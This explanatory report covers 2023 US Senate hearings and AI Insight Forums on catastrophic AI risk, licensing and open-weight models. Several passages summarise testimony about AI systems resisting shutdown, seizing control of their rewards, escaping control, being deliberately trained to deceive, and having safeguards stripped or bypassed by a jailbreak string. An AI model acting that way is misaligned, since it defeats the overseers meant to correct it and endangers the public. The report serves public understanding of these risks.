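All three witnesses worried about open-weight models. Amodei told the senators that a company running a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, change what it will do and cut off anyone who misuses it, but can do none of this once people have downloaded the model.

He was nevertheless the least critical of the three about existing models. He saw room for small and medium-sized open models and thought even the largest released so far carried fairly limited risks. He worried about where they might be in two or three years. He wanted Congress to challenge supporters of open release to find safeguards that users could not easily remove, but did not ask for a ban.

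Bengio wanted releases of large models to stop. Training a leading model cost about $100 million, he said, but anyone could adapt a published one very cheaply, for instance to behave like an internet troll. Since only a few companies could train such models, he thought the government could intervene at the training stage. In his written statement, he proposed that only license holders be allowed to have the code and trained versions of models above a certain level of ability. He also wanted universities to set up ethics boards for AI research, because a rich bad actor might use academic code to train a dangerous model.

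Russell told the senators he agreed with everything the other two had said, but he added different remedies. He wanted investigators to be able to trace a harmful output back to the model and its source. He also wanted open-source developers to consider whether they should be liable for misuse, and compared them to a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets with a warning label. In writing, he called the spread of software "essentially impossible" to police, so he put more hope in computers that check programs before running them.

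The evidence at the hearing was weak. Blumenthal mentioned that a group had altered Stable Diffusion, an image model, to make sexual pictures of people without their consent. This is a real harm and shows how people can repurpose an open model, but it has little to do with mass casualties. Bengio repeated Geoffrey Hinton's question of whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software. The comparison holds only if the models are that dangerous. It also leaves out the scientific benefits of open release, which Bengio had long championed.

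The panel included nobody from a company that published its models. Amodei had a commercial reason to dislike open releases, since Anthropic sold access to a closed model, so his favorable comments about existing open releases are more believable. His best argument was that a release cannot be undone. This justifies stricter tests for a model that a company intends to publish than for an equally capable one it will keep on its servers, but not a ban on publishing models that pass.

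### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Raji, the Berkeley researcher who attended the first forum, feared that licensing would entrench the leading companies. The headline of The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023) suggests that others had similar suspicions after Altman endorsed licensing in May.

Their concern makes economic sense. If a license cost $5 million in tests, audits and lawyers, it would add 5 percent to the price of a $100 million training run, but a start-up with $2 million could not apply at all. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that rules for the most advanced models would spare small developers. On these numbers, he is right about training, because a start-up that can't afford to train a frontier model doesn't need a license to do so.

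But Levine's reply does not cover Bengio's version, which would also restrict who could obtain the most capable models that others have trained. Many small companies and university groups can't train a large model but can adapt a published one. They would need their own license or have to buy access from a license holder, quite possibly a competitor.

Bengio recognized the danger that licensing would concentrate power in a few corporations. He proposed requiring a substantial fraction of license holders to spread the benefits of AI, through public funding or a duty to serve the public good. This might produce something like a public laboratory alongside the companies. It would help more people benefit from AI, but it would not let excluded start-ups into the market. Bengio gave no estimate of the cost, which would be considerable at $100 million for each large model.

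Russell argued that licenses need not be onerous. He wrote that American restaurants need about ten permits to open, yet some 50,000 new ones open every year. The comparison helps rebut the claim that any license stifles an industry. But restaurant owners know what an inspector will look for, while Russell conceded that nobody could yet define a safe AI system. Applicants could therefore wait a long time for regulators to decide, which would be harder on small companies than on large ones.

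Established companies can also put more pressure on the regulator. Lazzaro (2023) reported in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Blumenthal, who favored an agency, told the witnesses that agencies often become captives of the industries they regulate. He proposed the right to sue as a remedy, which would give outsiders some recourse but would not make a license easier to get.

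The objection is a good reason to license only the training and release of the most capable models, and to exempt the smaller companies that build on them. It is a weaker reason to reject licensing altogether, because the danger Amodei and Bengio described would come from a model's abilities, and a rule that exempted the largest developers would miss the models most likely to have dangerous ones.

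Anthropic's position was mixed. Its co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing the month before, and Amodei's testimony never asked for a license by name. But a law that forbids releasing a model until it passes official tests is close to a license for that model. The main difference is that a licensing agency could also bar a company from the field. Amodei was unclear about which models would need testing. He recommended tests for "new and more powerful models" but also suggested requiring them for "all models", which would be much harder on small developers.

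In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, revived the accusation in response to an essay by Clark about the dangers of AI, which Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) describes. Sacks said that Anthropic was pursuing "regulatory capture" through "fear-mongering", and blamed it for state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Amodei answered with a long statement saying that Anthropic supported AI start-ups, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

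## What did safety advocates say at the closed forums?

Bengio and Russell returned to the Senate on 6 December 2023 for the eighth AI Insight Forum, "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Everyone on their July panel had feared a catastrophe, but this forum had 15 other guests, and some people in the room said the chance of a catastrophe was zero. Other safety advocates had already spoken at the first two forums, although neither was about catastrophe.

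### Musk, Harris and Tegmark at the early forums

Axios (2023) reported that Elon Musk spoke briefly to reporters outside the Capitol on the day of the first forum. He called the issue one of "civilizational risk", but that remark didn't explain why he was worried.

According to press accounts, Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, told the forum that his group had stripped the safeguards from Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, and that the model then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg reportedly answered that the same information was already on the internet. Both could have been right. The important question was how much more the model helped than a search engine would, and Anthropic had not measured that either when Amodei testified in July.

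Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attended the second forum, on innovation, on 24 October. He was also president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the March letter. Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, divided AI into narrow systems, general systems that people can control, and "uncontrollable" systems far beyond human ability. He argued that the first two groups could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had thought of, so there was no need to build the third. This is a good reply to people who treat every limit on AI as a loss of medicines and energy. But he defined superintelligence as something people could not control, which was the point his opponents disputed.

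He also argued that regulation could protect innovation. He wrote that the United States authorized no new nuclear plants for more than 30 years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Rising costs also hurt the nuclear industry, so the accident was probably not the only cause. Still, a company that wants to sell AI for decades has reason to fear a competitor's disaster.

Tegmark asked for AI systems to be independently audited and licensed before release, and for uncontrollable systems to be denied licenses until the country had adequate protections. He wanted buyers and renters of large amounts of computing hardware to register, and a central federal authority to oversee general-purpose AI. He also wanted developers to be liable for harm, without the protection of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

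Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was a guest at the same session, according to the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. One of his partners, Martin Casado, argued against the safety advocates in December. The statements were written in advance, so they cannot show whether Tegmark and Andreessen argued with each other.

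### The record of the eighth forum

The eighth forum lasted two hours. Schumer and Young led the first hour, on risks, and Rounds and Heinrich led the second, on solutions. The hosts published their own remarks and the guests' statements, but no transcript.

Senator Schumer's office lists statements from 15 of the 17 guests. The list omits Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown, although Chang's statement is on Schumer's website. Statements could be up to five pages long and were due before the event.

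Bourgon, Russell, Omaar and Bell all described the closed discussion to Miller. Two of them were safety witnesses and none worked for a company or an investor, so the public has heard less about it from the company guests.

Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, asked the guests to discuss the risks "in concrete and sober terms" and to consider what guardrails, if any, the country needed. He also asked them to stop comparing AI to fire, electricity, nuclear power or bioweapons. Some of the written statements already contained such comparisons. Andrew Ng had compared AI to electricity, Russell had compared regulating it to regulating nuclear power, and Bengio had pointed out that governments know where uranium is.

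### The p(doom) round

Schumer's first question was not in his prepared text. According to Miller, he gave each guest thirty seconds or less to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)" for AGI. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. P(hope) is a much less common term, presumably for the probability that AGI turns out well, and the published accounts don't include anyone's answer to it. One guest told Axios that the exercise was "kind of surreal" and that answers were "all over the place", while other people declined to give one (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023). Schumer declined to tell Axios his own answer.

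The question was also too vague for the answers to be comparable. By these accounts, it included no time frame and no assumption about new regulation. Two people with the same view of the technology could give very different numbers if only one of them expected Congress to act.

Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a probability in the double digits. He told Miller that he did not think much about the exact number. It might be a coin flip (50 percent), two heads in a row (25 percent) or Russian roulette (about 17 percent), and he found all of them unacceptably high. This makes sense for someone who would want the same policy in each case, but a senator weighing that policy's drawbacks might still want to know the number.

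Russell rejected the question, telling Miller that doom was "a decision problem" and that people were deciding what would happen, not predicting the weather. He was right that a single forecast hides the effect of policy, but good decisions also need probabilities. Schumer could have asked each guest for two estimates, one under existing law and one under the guest's own proposals. The difference would have shown the senators how much each guest expected those proposals to help.

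Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, also gave Miller no number. She said her range for AGI was about the same as for other unproven, hypothetical risks, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator.

According to Russell, "a number of people" said zero. Neither Miller nor Axios names them. In a later conversation with Young, published by Casado's firm, a16z, Casado confirmed that he had been asked the question but did not repeat his answer. When he asked Young the same question, the senator said "low, but not non-existent".

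### Did money explain the zeros?

Russell told Miller that the people who said zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest, including people who worked for AI companies or invested in them. If he remembered correctly, this was probably not a coincidence. Seven of the 17 guests came from companies or investment firms. If four guests had said zero for reasons unrelated to their employers, the chance that all four would come from those seven is about 1.5 percent. The number who actually said zero isn't public, so this calculation is only an illustration.

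It doesn't show that money caused the belief. People who think AI might kill everyone are presumably less likely to invest in it or start a company that sells it, so the belief may often have come first.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI had as much at stake as anyone, and both wrote that catastrophic risk needed serious work. Russell was describing only the people who put the risk at zero, so their statements don't contradict him. They do show that working for an AI company doesn't determine what someone says about the risk.

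The skeptics also questioned the motives behind the warnings. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, wrote that large companies gained from fear of AI because it led to rules that kept out competitors, that nonprofits raised money by fighting "phantoms", and that individuals earned speaking fees. He granted that some people were sincere. By his reasoning, Kaplan's warnings could serve Anthropic's interests, though on Russell's account Ng's own reassurance could serve his investment firm. Since almost everyone could be accused of self-interest, the senators would have learned more from comparing the arguments.

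### Bourgon's case for expecting loss of control

MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, founded in 2000, that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Most of the safety witnesses told Congress that loss of control was possible. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, argued that it was the outcome to expect. His argument goes roughly like this:

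1. Developers will probably soon be able to build systems that beat people at most cognitive tasks. Bourgon gave no date of his own, but he cited a growing number of researchers who thought human-level AI was increasingly likely within ten years.
2. Progress will not stop at the human level. Once AI could play chess well, it quickly and permanently passed the best players. He expected the same in science, persuasion and planning how to gain power.
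3. Less intelligent beings have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. Humans have driven many species to extinction without hating them, because human goals conflicted with what those species needed.
4. People would therefore have to make the systems want what people want, which requires at least a deep understanding of how they work.
5. Nobody has that understanding. Developers design a learning process, and it produces trillions of numbers that they can't interpret. Bourgon compared this to growing something instead of building it.
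6. After more than ten years of research, nobody is close to solving alignment, and it could take generations.
7. If developers build smarter-than-human AI before then, people will lose control of it, and the most likely result is human extinction.

He added that the AI systems of 2023 were not an existential threat.

Bourgon's argument is weakest where it goes from ignorance to extinction. If nobody understands a system, nobody can guarantee that its goals are safe, but it doesn't follow that they will be deadly. Farmers bred useful animals for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Those animals were not smarter than the farmers, and Bourgon would say that this difference is the whole problem. Still, he needed to show why training would usually produce goals that conflict with human survival. His comparison with other species doesn't show this, since humans were not trained on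 anything those species wanted.

His written claim that extinction was the most likely outcome applies only if developers build the systems before solving alignment, so it is consistent with his double-digit p(doom). Someone who gave that scenario a 50 percent chance, and extinction an 80 percent chance if it happened, would have a p(doom) of at least 40 percent.

### What Bourgon asked for

In domestic policy, Bourgon preferred to create a new federal office that could license frontier model development. Until that existed, he wanted developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had announced the month before. The institute could stop development if the results revealed a national security emergency. He also suggested clearer liability rules and more money for research on testing.

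President Biden's executive order of 30 October already required developers to report the results of their tests. In a footnote to the official copy of his *Written statement* (2023), Bourgon observed that the order did not clearly require them to run any. A company that must report its test results but doesn't have to test has a reason not to. The point was useful, and Congress could easily have fixed the gap without taking any view on extinction.

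His international proposals were much more ambitious. The United States would lead a coalition whose members agreed not to build smarter-than-human AI until there was a scientific consensus that it was safe. They would use export controls to keep advanced chips from countries that stayed out. A registry would record where the chips were, who owned them and what they were for. Eventually, all the most advanced AI hardware might sit in a limited number of monitored computing clusters, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

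Few senators were likely to accept the last condition. At the national security forum that afternoon, technology executives asked for more money for military AI, and Alex Karp of Palantir told Axios that it should receive one percent of the Pentagon's budget. The consensus requirement would also be difficult. The guests' risk estimates that morning ranged from zero to double digits, so a test that required experts to agree could have blocked development for a very long time, which Bourgon would probably have considered an advantage.

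### Bengio and Russell's new arguments

In July, Bengio had concentrated on faulty instructions and on why a system might resist being turned off. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, now described several ways an AI system could come to have dangerous goals:

- Someone could tell a powerful system to make its own survival its main goal. Bengio noted that some researchers had openly said they wanted AI to replace humanity.
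- Developers can't reliably give a system the goals and limits they want. Researchers had found a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer questions it was supposed to refuse.
- Nobody can state human moral judgments formally, so developers reward good behavior and penalize bad behavior instead. A capable system might come to want the reward itself, and take control of it from the people who give it out.

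Bengio wrote that theoretical results show the third problem will occur in a sufficiently capable system trained with rewards. These results depend on assumptions about how the system learns and plans, and he did not discuss whether real models met them. He conceded that anyone can be only so confident about dangers that nobody has reproduced in a laboratory.

He also described a slower route in which no machine rebels. Organizations might hand over more and more decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper and because their competitors are doing the same. Checking those decisions takes effort, so people would check less, and eventually they might not really be in charge. This is easier to believe than a sudden takeover because each step would be an ordinary business decision.

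Bengio's main request was for developers of potentially catastrophic systems to prove them safe before full training and again before release. He also wanted a regulator to hold a one-way off-switch. He said a developer might not unplug a dangerous system, because it might have ordered the bad behavior or be making too much money to stop it. A regulator's switch addresses both cases. It wouldn't help much with a system that had already copied itself elsewhere, or with the gradual handover, because by then people would depend on the system.

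*Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) mostly shortened his July testimony but added new examples of misuse. In one, from the British government's AI summit in November, a member of the UK's AI Safety Institute showed a language model writing a phishing letter to a fictional Harvard student. The letter described a problem with registration and fees and linked to a fake login page that would capture the student's password. Russell also cited an estimate that Russia's 2016 disinformation campaign against the United States, which cost about $20 million, could now be repeated for about $1,000. That seems too low for a whole campaign, since someone would still have to get the material in front of voters.

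Russell again wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross certain "red lines", such as copying themselves or breaking into other computers. He added that every copy of an open-source system must register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. But he also wrote that it was "trivially easy" to remove the safeguards from open-source models, and a determined user could presumably remove the shutdown code too. The rule might therefore prevent responsible companies from publishing their models while doing little about copies that criminals already had.

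### Kaplan and Mądry

In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) based his concern on how predictably AI had improved. He and his colleagues had found in 2019 that models became predictably more capable as developers made them larger and trained them on more data. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold each year. Training one still cost far less than the Hubble telescope, so he thought there was plenty of room for growth.

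He argued for caution because systems nearly as intelligent and aware of their surroundings as their designers might be difficult to control, and because rapid progress could disrupt employment and the balance of power between countries. But he acknowledged that nearly everyone who had called their own work one of the biggest developments in history had been wrong, and that making AI safe might be easy.

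Kaplan also defended Anthropic's decision to build the kind of model it worried about. He argued that some safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, so researchers needed such systems to study them. One of Anthropic's projects was to deliberately train small models to deceive people and measure how the tendency changed with size. Kaplan admitted that this kind of research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. Part of his answer was a company policy that required Anthropic to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. His argument is reasonable but very convenient for a company that sells frontier models, and the senators should have asked what evidence would persuade Anthropic to stop.

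*Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023) described a new team at OpenAI that would measure and forecast catastrophic risk. The team would start with the risks from personalized persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that act on their own. Mądry wanted to move the discussion "beyond hypothetical scenarios" to measurements. He said OpenAI would set thresholds that triggered changes in its security and development, but he did not say what the thresholds were.

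Neither Kaplan nor Mądry directly asked Congress for anything in writing, whereas Altman had requested a licensing agency in May and Amodei had requested mandatory tests in July. Kaplan said only that voluntary company policies could be a prototype for later regulation. Bourgon mentioned Anthropic's policy by name and thought such policies were too new to prevent a catastrophe in the short term, especially when investors were offering companies so much money to keep going. Bourgon had the better argument, because a company can rewrite a voluntary policy when it becomes expensive.

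### Black holes and one in ten million

In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar explained why she had compared AGI to a particle accelerator. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened in 2008, some people feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists had written papers about the possibility, and newspapers made the fear worse. Nothing happened, and Omaar thought halting the research would have been wrong.

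The comparison is a fair reminder that a frightening idea isn't necessarily a likely one, but it is a much poorer guide to how likely AGI is. Physicists had a well-tested theory, and cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying anything. AI has no such natural experiment. Several companies also said openly that they were trying to build AGI, whereas nobody was trying to make a dangerous black hole.

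Omaar did not want Congress to ignore the risk, and she proposed an institute modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define AGI, develop tests for it and prepare a plan in case someone built it. Companies could take part voluntarily. An agreed definition would have helped everyone at the forum. But if Bourgon was right, a warning issued once AGI existed would come too late.

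Ng proposed estimating the risk by listing the steps to a catastrophe and multiplying their probabilities. For extinction within 100 years, he gave three:

| Step | Ng's estimate |
|---|---|
| A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Less than 1 in 1,000 |
| Other leading systems fail to notice it and help stop it | Less than 1 in 100 |
| It gains the ability to kill everyone | Less than 1 in 100 |

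The product is 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and said some of his assumptions were debatable, though he believed the true risk was vanishingly small.

His method is much better than asking for a number in thirty seconds, because people can see where they disagree. But the result depends almost entirely on the inputs. Someone who chose 10 percent for the first step and 30 percent for each of the others would get 0.9 percent, 90,000 times higher than his estimate. The steps also aren't independent, because a system clever enough to hide from the others would be more likely to find a way to kill people. Ng considered only a sudden takeover by one system, so Bengio's gradual handover would need a separate calculation.

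Russell told Miller that skeptics were entitled to doubt the risk if they knew how to solve the control problem, but nobody at the forum said they did. This standard is too strict, because it was reasonable to doubt that a collider would make a black hole even though nobody knew how to stop one from swallowing the Earth. A skeptic without a solution does need some other reason to think the dangerous system won't appear, and Ng at least tried to give one.

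### Motors, models and open source

Ng mainly argued that Congress should regulate applications and leave the underlying technology alone. An electric motor can go into a blender, a car or a weapons laboratory, and the government regulates those uses instead of limiting horsepower. He therefore objected to rules based on how much computation went into a model. He preferred stricter rules for risky uses and for products that reached many people.

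Bengio's written statement contains a reply of sorts. He argued that nobody knows what an advanced model will be able to do before training it, so a regulator needs some rough sign of danger, and computation was the best available. He expected the threshold to change as methods improved. His argument was stronger than Ng's on catastrophic risk, though Ng's approach works well for medical devices and loans. A small motor can run the equipment in a weapons laboratory just as a large one can, but a small model may lack the knowledge to help the person using it. Loss of control could also begin inside a company, before there was any application to regulate.

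Ng compared an AI system's suggestions for making a biological weapon to advice on winning an Olympic medal, which is hard to do even with a good plan. Most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to agree. He also expected an early warning, because drug companies would probably produce many cheap new cures before a terrorist could make a sophisticated weapon. That assumption may be wrong, since a weapon doesn't have to be safe for patients or pass clinical trials.

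Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, made a broader attack on what he called "AI doomerism". He wrote that people who predicted the end of humanity offered little or no data, and that their fears could lead to rules that held back useful technology. He especially opposed limits on open-source AI, where thousands of outsiders could find and repair faults.

Many of the safety advocates' claims lacked data, as Bengio partly conceded. But Casado himself cited nothing to support his claim that the industry had recently "solved" the problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions, and the claim was wrong. Kaplan, whose company was among the leaders in that research, was optimistic about the problem but called it very difficult. Russell and Bourgon wrote that nobody really understood the models. Casado's argument about outsiders finding faults works for ordinary software,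 which programmers can read, but publishing a model's trillions of numbers doesn't allow the same kind of inspection.

Bengio responded more directly to the case for open models. He wrote that someone had removed Llama 2's safety protections for a few hundred dollars, and that once people had copied a model onto countless machines, nobody could tell where it was or what it was doing. He agreed with Casado that one company with a far superior closed model would be dangerous. He recommended the group of nonprofit laboratories he had proposed in July, with a regulator deciding which powerful models a company could publish.

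Omaar told Miller that the guests also discussed whether the warnings were an attempt at regulatory capture. The attendees Miller interviewed said the group quickly dismissed the idea. The dismissal can't have persuaded everyone, because Ng and Casado had both made the accusation in writing.

### China and the cost of slowing down

Casado warned that heavy regulation would let China overtake the United States in military power and in influence over how the world uses AI. Bourgon answered that the international coalition would let countries regulate or pause AI without sending the work to a rival. This is logical, but the coalition only helps if China joins or can't get the chips.

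Hannas and Chang (2023) wrote in *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum* that some colleagues believed America was far enough ahead to slow down for a while, but that nobody could say how long the lead would last. They thought the country didn't know enough to settle the question. Both had worked on Chinese scientific sources for the CIA before moving to Georgetown. China had about 100,000 people following foreign science and technology, while the United States probably had fewer than 100 analysts with the language and technical skills to follow China's. They asked for a national center to monitor Chinese progress using public sources.

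Their proposal would have been useful to both sides. If China turned out to be far behind, Casado's objection to safety rules would be weaker, and if it was close, Bourgon's coalition would be more urgent but harder to arrange. The proposal would have cost very little compared with what the companies were spending.

### Harms that already existed

Janet Haven, who ran the research institute Data & Society, wanted Congress to start with people AI was already hurting. Her *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023) listed racial bias in medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits, and civil rights abuses by police. She called hypothetical AI threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable". She wrote that politicians who acted to prevent nuclear war already knew what nuclear weapons did to people, and that there was no comparable evidence about AI.

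The nuclear comparison is strong, but "unfalsifiable" is an exaggeration. Haven herself praised researchers for testing whether AI could help create new poisons and weapons. Testers can also check whether a model deceives people or copies itself. They can't run the final disaster as an experiment, and the safety advocates answered that waiting for that evidence would mean waiting too long.

Haven's most useful argument was that laws on testing before release, reporting, and the right to refuse unsafe systems would help patients who faced biased algorithms and also build the institutions needed to spot new dangers. This is partly true. A government that had spent five years auditing hiring software would be better prepared to audit a frontier model. But it would have to look for different things, because a model could treat every job applicant fairly and still help someone make a virus.

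She also objected to the usual meaning of alignment, because a system can do exactly what its developer intends, and the developer may intend something harmful. Bengio agreed, and saw control of AI by people seeking power as a separate danger that technical work would not remove.

Renée Cummings, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, wrote about the psychological damage that automated decisions can cause. In *A Trauma-Informed Approach to Auditing Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (Cummings, 2023), she asked for audits that consider trauma and involve the affected communities. She mentioned algorithms that might go wrong in real time but did not discuss whether machines could escape human control, so her statement neither supports nor rebuts Bourgon's.

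Okezue Bell, president of the nonprofit Fidutam, told Miller that the most contentious question was whether AGI should be the main doomsday scenario. He said many guests thought AGI was possible and would arrive very soon. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* described a somewhat different split, in which some guests feared AGI and others doubted that anyone would build it in the near term. Bell thought that discrimination and disinformation might "snowball" into existential risks, and that dealing with them early would help prevent that. This could work for a danger such as the slow collapse of democratic institutions, but it is hard to see how it would stop a system that pursued the wrong goal from the beginning.

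At the end, Schumer (2023) listed points on which he thought everyone could agree, in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*. One was that alignment research was key to reducing existential risk and that the federal government should help it happen quickly. The guests who had put that risk at zero presumably disagreed, although they might have supported the research for other reasons.

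## How did senators respond to the warnings at the time?

Senators rarely argued with the safety witnesses. At the July hearing, nobody on the subcommittee told Amodei, Bengio or Russell that their fears were exaggerated. Blumenthal took up their warnings and added some of his own, while Hawley, Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, mostly asked about other things. Jon Ossoff, the fifth senator listed as present, does not speak in the printed record. At other hearings that year, a few senators said they were frightened, and several wanted an agency to license AI, though their reasons had little to do with catastrophe.

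### Blumenthal's change of emphasis

Blumenthal opened the May hearing by saying that losing millions of jobs was perhaps "the biggest nightmare". This was probably why he thought Altman's old remark about a threat to humanity's existence might refer to jobs. But before the hearing ended, he mentioned talking to Altman privately and said the danger from more capable systems might be closer than many people appreciated, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee record.

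By 25 July, Senator Richard Blumenthal was putting extinction first. "The dangers are not just extinction but loss of jobs," he told the witnesses. He said people in Connecticut kept using the word "scary", and that their attention was held by the idea of an out-of-control machine that copied itself and perhaps created viruses. He meant it as praise when he said the witnesses' statements had reinforced such nightmares.

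The agency Blumenthal wanted would write rules and also fund research on countermeasures against out-of-control AI. Bengio had asked for something similar, but he wanted several allied countries to share the work. Blumenthal thought a single American agency would make that cooperation easier.

Blumenthal did not always take the witnesses' points as they had meant them. Russell had told the story of Rutherford and the chain reaction to show how suddenly a dangerous technology can arrive. Blumenthal took it as proof that people can do what experts call impossible, added the Manhattan Project and the moon landing, and concluded that the country could manage AI too. His examples of superhuman AI were a system that decided on its own that Joe Biden should not be president and another that decided to poison Washington's water. These systems resemble a terrorist more than the machines Bengio and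 Russell had described, which do harm while pursuing a badly chosen goal. A regulator looking for malice could easily miss such a machine because it would seem to be doing its job.

### "A couple of years away"

Blumenthal probably mixed up two forecasts when he told the panel that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away. In his opening remarks, he said that "a number of" the witnesses expected the worst biological dangers in two years, but only Amodei had given a figure like that. Blumenthal then applied roughly the same figure to superhuman AI.

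Amodei separated the two dangers again in his answer. Bengio began his correction with "I completely agree," then repeated that it could take a couple of decades. The correction was so polite that it would have been easy to miss, and Blumenthal did not respond to it. His office's summary the next day, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Bengio's factor of 100 from the same answer but leaves out the timeline.

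The mistake mattered because Blumenthal was proposing a new agency. If superhuman AI had really been two years away, Congress would have had to rely mostly on existing agencies, but with twenty years it could have built a good new one.

### Nobody expected a pause

In May, Blumenthal opposed a pause, saying that adversaries were moving ahead and that stopping outright would mean "sticking our head in the sand". He dismissed a pause again in July, though with less hostility, and compared AI development to a gold rush without law enforcement.

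Cory Booker also said in May that "nobody's pausing" because no enforcement body could force companies to stop. He was right, but the senators had spent much of the morning discussing whether to create an agency with power over those companies. Even Marcus said a pause wasn't realistic.

Hawley asked more about a pause than anyone else. After Montgomery said companies should use the time to work on ethics instead, Hawley asked her whether a pause would help them develop safety standards, but he did not say whether he wanted one.

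### Support for an agency, for other reasons

In May, some of the strongest support for licensing came from senators who said little or nothing about losing control of AI. Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, since nobody can just decide to build a reactor. He called licensing the simplest solution and wanted an agency that could revoke licenses. Most of his examples came from social media, such as a mother who complains three times that her child is being bullied and gets no reply. He also asked Altman whether AI could let a drone choose its own target. Altman said it could, but that this shouldn't be allowed.

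Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that the country "absolutely" needed an agency because Congress could never keep up with technology. He saw disinformation as in many ways the biggest threat. Mazie Hirono doubted that anyone could design a license for such a broad technology, but she agreed with Altman that AGI could cause major harm and that existing rules might not be enough.

The safety witnesses did not need to convince senators of the risk of extinction to win support for an agency. But Congress might create an agency to deal with bullying and false news, without the staff or legal power to test a model for biological dangers.

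Other senators doubted that any agency would work. Hawley said that for a century agencies had usually ended up under the control of the industries they regulated, and he wanted to let people sue AI companies instead. When Marcus objected that lawsuits can take a decade, Hawley asked whether he thought they would be slower than Congress. Even Blumenthal said there were five failures of government regulation for every success, and that companies would "run circles around" an agency without enough scientists.

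### Kennedy's hypothesis and Romney's fear

In May, John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume three things: that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might rush to regulate it anyway and damage it, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use it, on purpose or by accident, to "kill all of us." He then asked each witness which reforms they would choose. The second assumption was a warning against regulation. He never said how likely he thought the third was, though the remark is easy to misread as a prediction.

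Only Altman referred to the third assumption directly, when he proposed tests for dangerous capabilities. Kennedy asked him to send more information, then asked whether he would be qualified to run such an agency and whether he made a lot of money. Kennedy used the rest of his time on Altman's pay, and told Altman he needed a lawyer after learning that he had no shares in OpenAI.

Mitt Romney, the senior Republican at the hearing on 19 September, sounded much more frightened. He said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He had already said in his opening remarks, before the witnesses testified, that he was among those more terrified than hopeful, according to KSL's *Sen. Mitt Romney says he is 'terrified about AI' at Senate hearing*.

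Romney worried mainly about how enemies might use AI. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Romney Leads Senate Hearing on Addressing Potential Threats Posed by AI* describes his concern as whether the government could protect the country from attacks planned with AI and other new technologies. Matheny and Alstott focused on this more than Bengio did. Romney continued to work on the issue and later proposed a framework on extreme risks with three other senators.

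### Google, Taiwan and Kenya

In his opening remarks in July, Hawley described his own idea of a disaster, a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and acted like governments. He called that "the true nightmare" and listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security.

Hawley got Amodei to confirm the rough size of Google's stake in Anthropic, then brought up Microsoft's reported stake of close to 49 percent in OpenAI. He asked whether Google planned to build Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, into its search engine, where it might learn what held each user's attention. Amodei said this wasn't happening at the time and described the principles Anthropic trained Claude to follow. Hawley asked whether those principles included not helping massive companies make a profit.

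In his second round of questions, Hawley took up Amodei's first recommendation, securing the supply chain, and asked about banning Chinese components. Amodei said he didn't know much about that and was more worried about American chips and models ending up in the wrong hands. Hawley then asked what a successful Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production. Russell said that if it happened the next day, the United States would be in "a huge amount of trouble", and that he understood there were plans to sabotage the Taiwanese chip factories. Hawley pointed out that this would be the best case.

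Hawley next cited that day's Wall Street Journal article about workers in Kenya who had screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT. He said they earned an average of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, while OpenAI thought they were getting more than $12. Amodei replied that Anthropic's training method needed less of this work, and that more than 75 percent of its contractors' workers were in the United States and Canada. Hawley, who had just called the work psychologically harmful, then asked why American workers should not have these jobs.

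Hawley's questions about chip supplies were relevant to the witnesses' warnings, because those supplies directly affect who can build dangerous models. Near the end of the hearing, he also asked each witness what Congress should do right away, which gave Amodei the chance to repeat his warning about biological attacks.

### Fake voices, private data and country music

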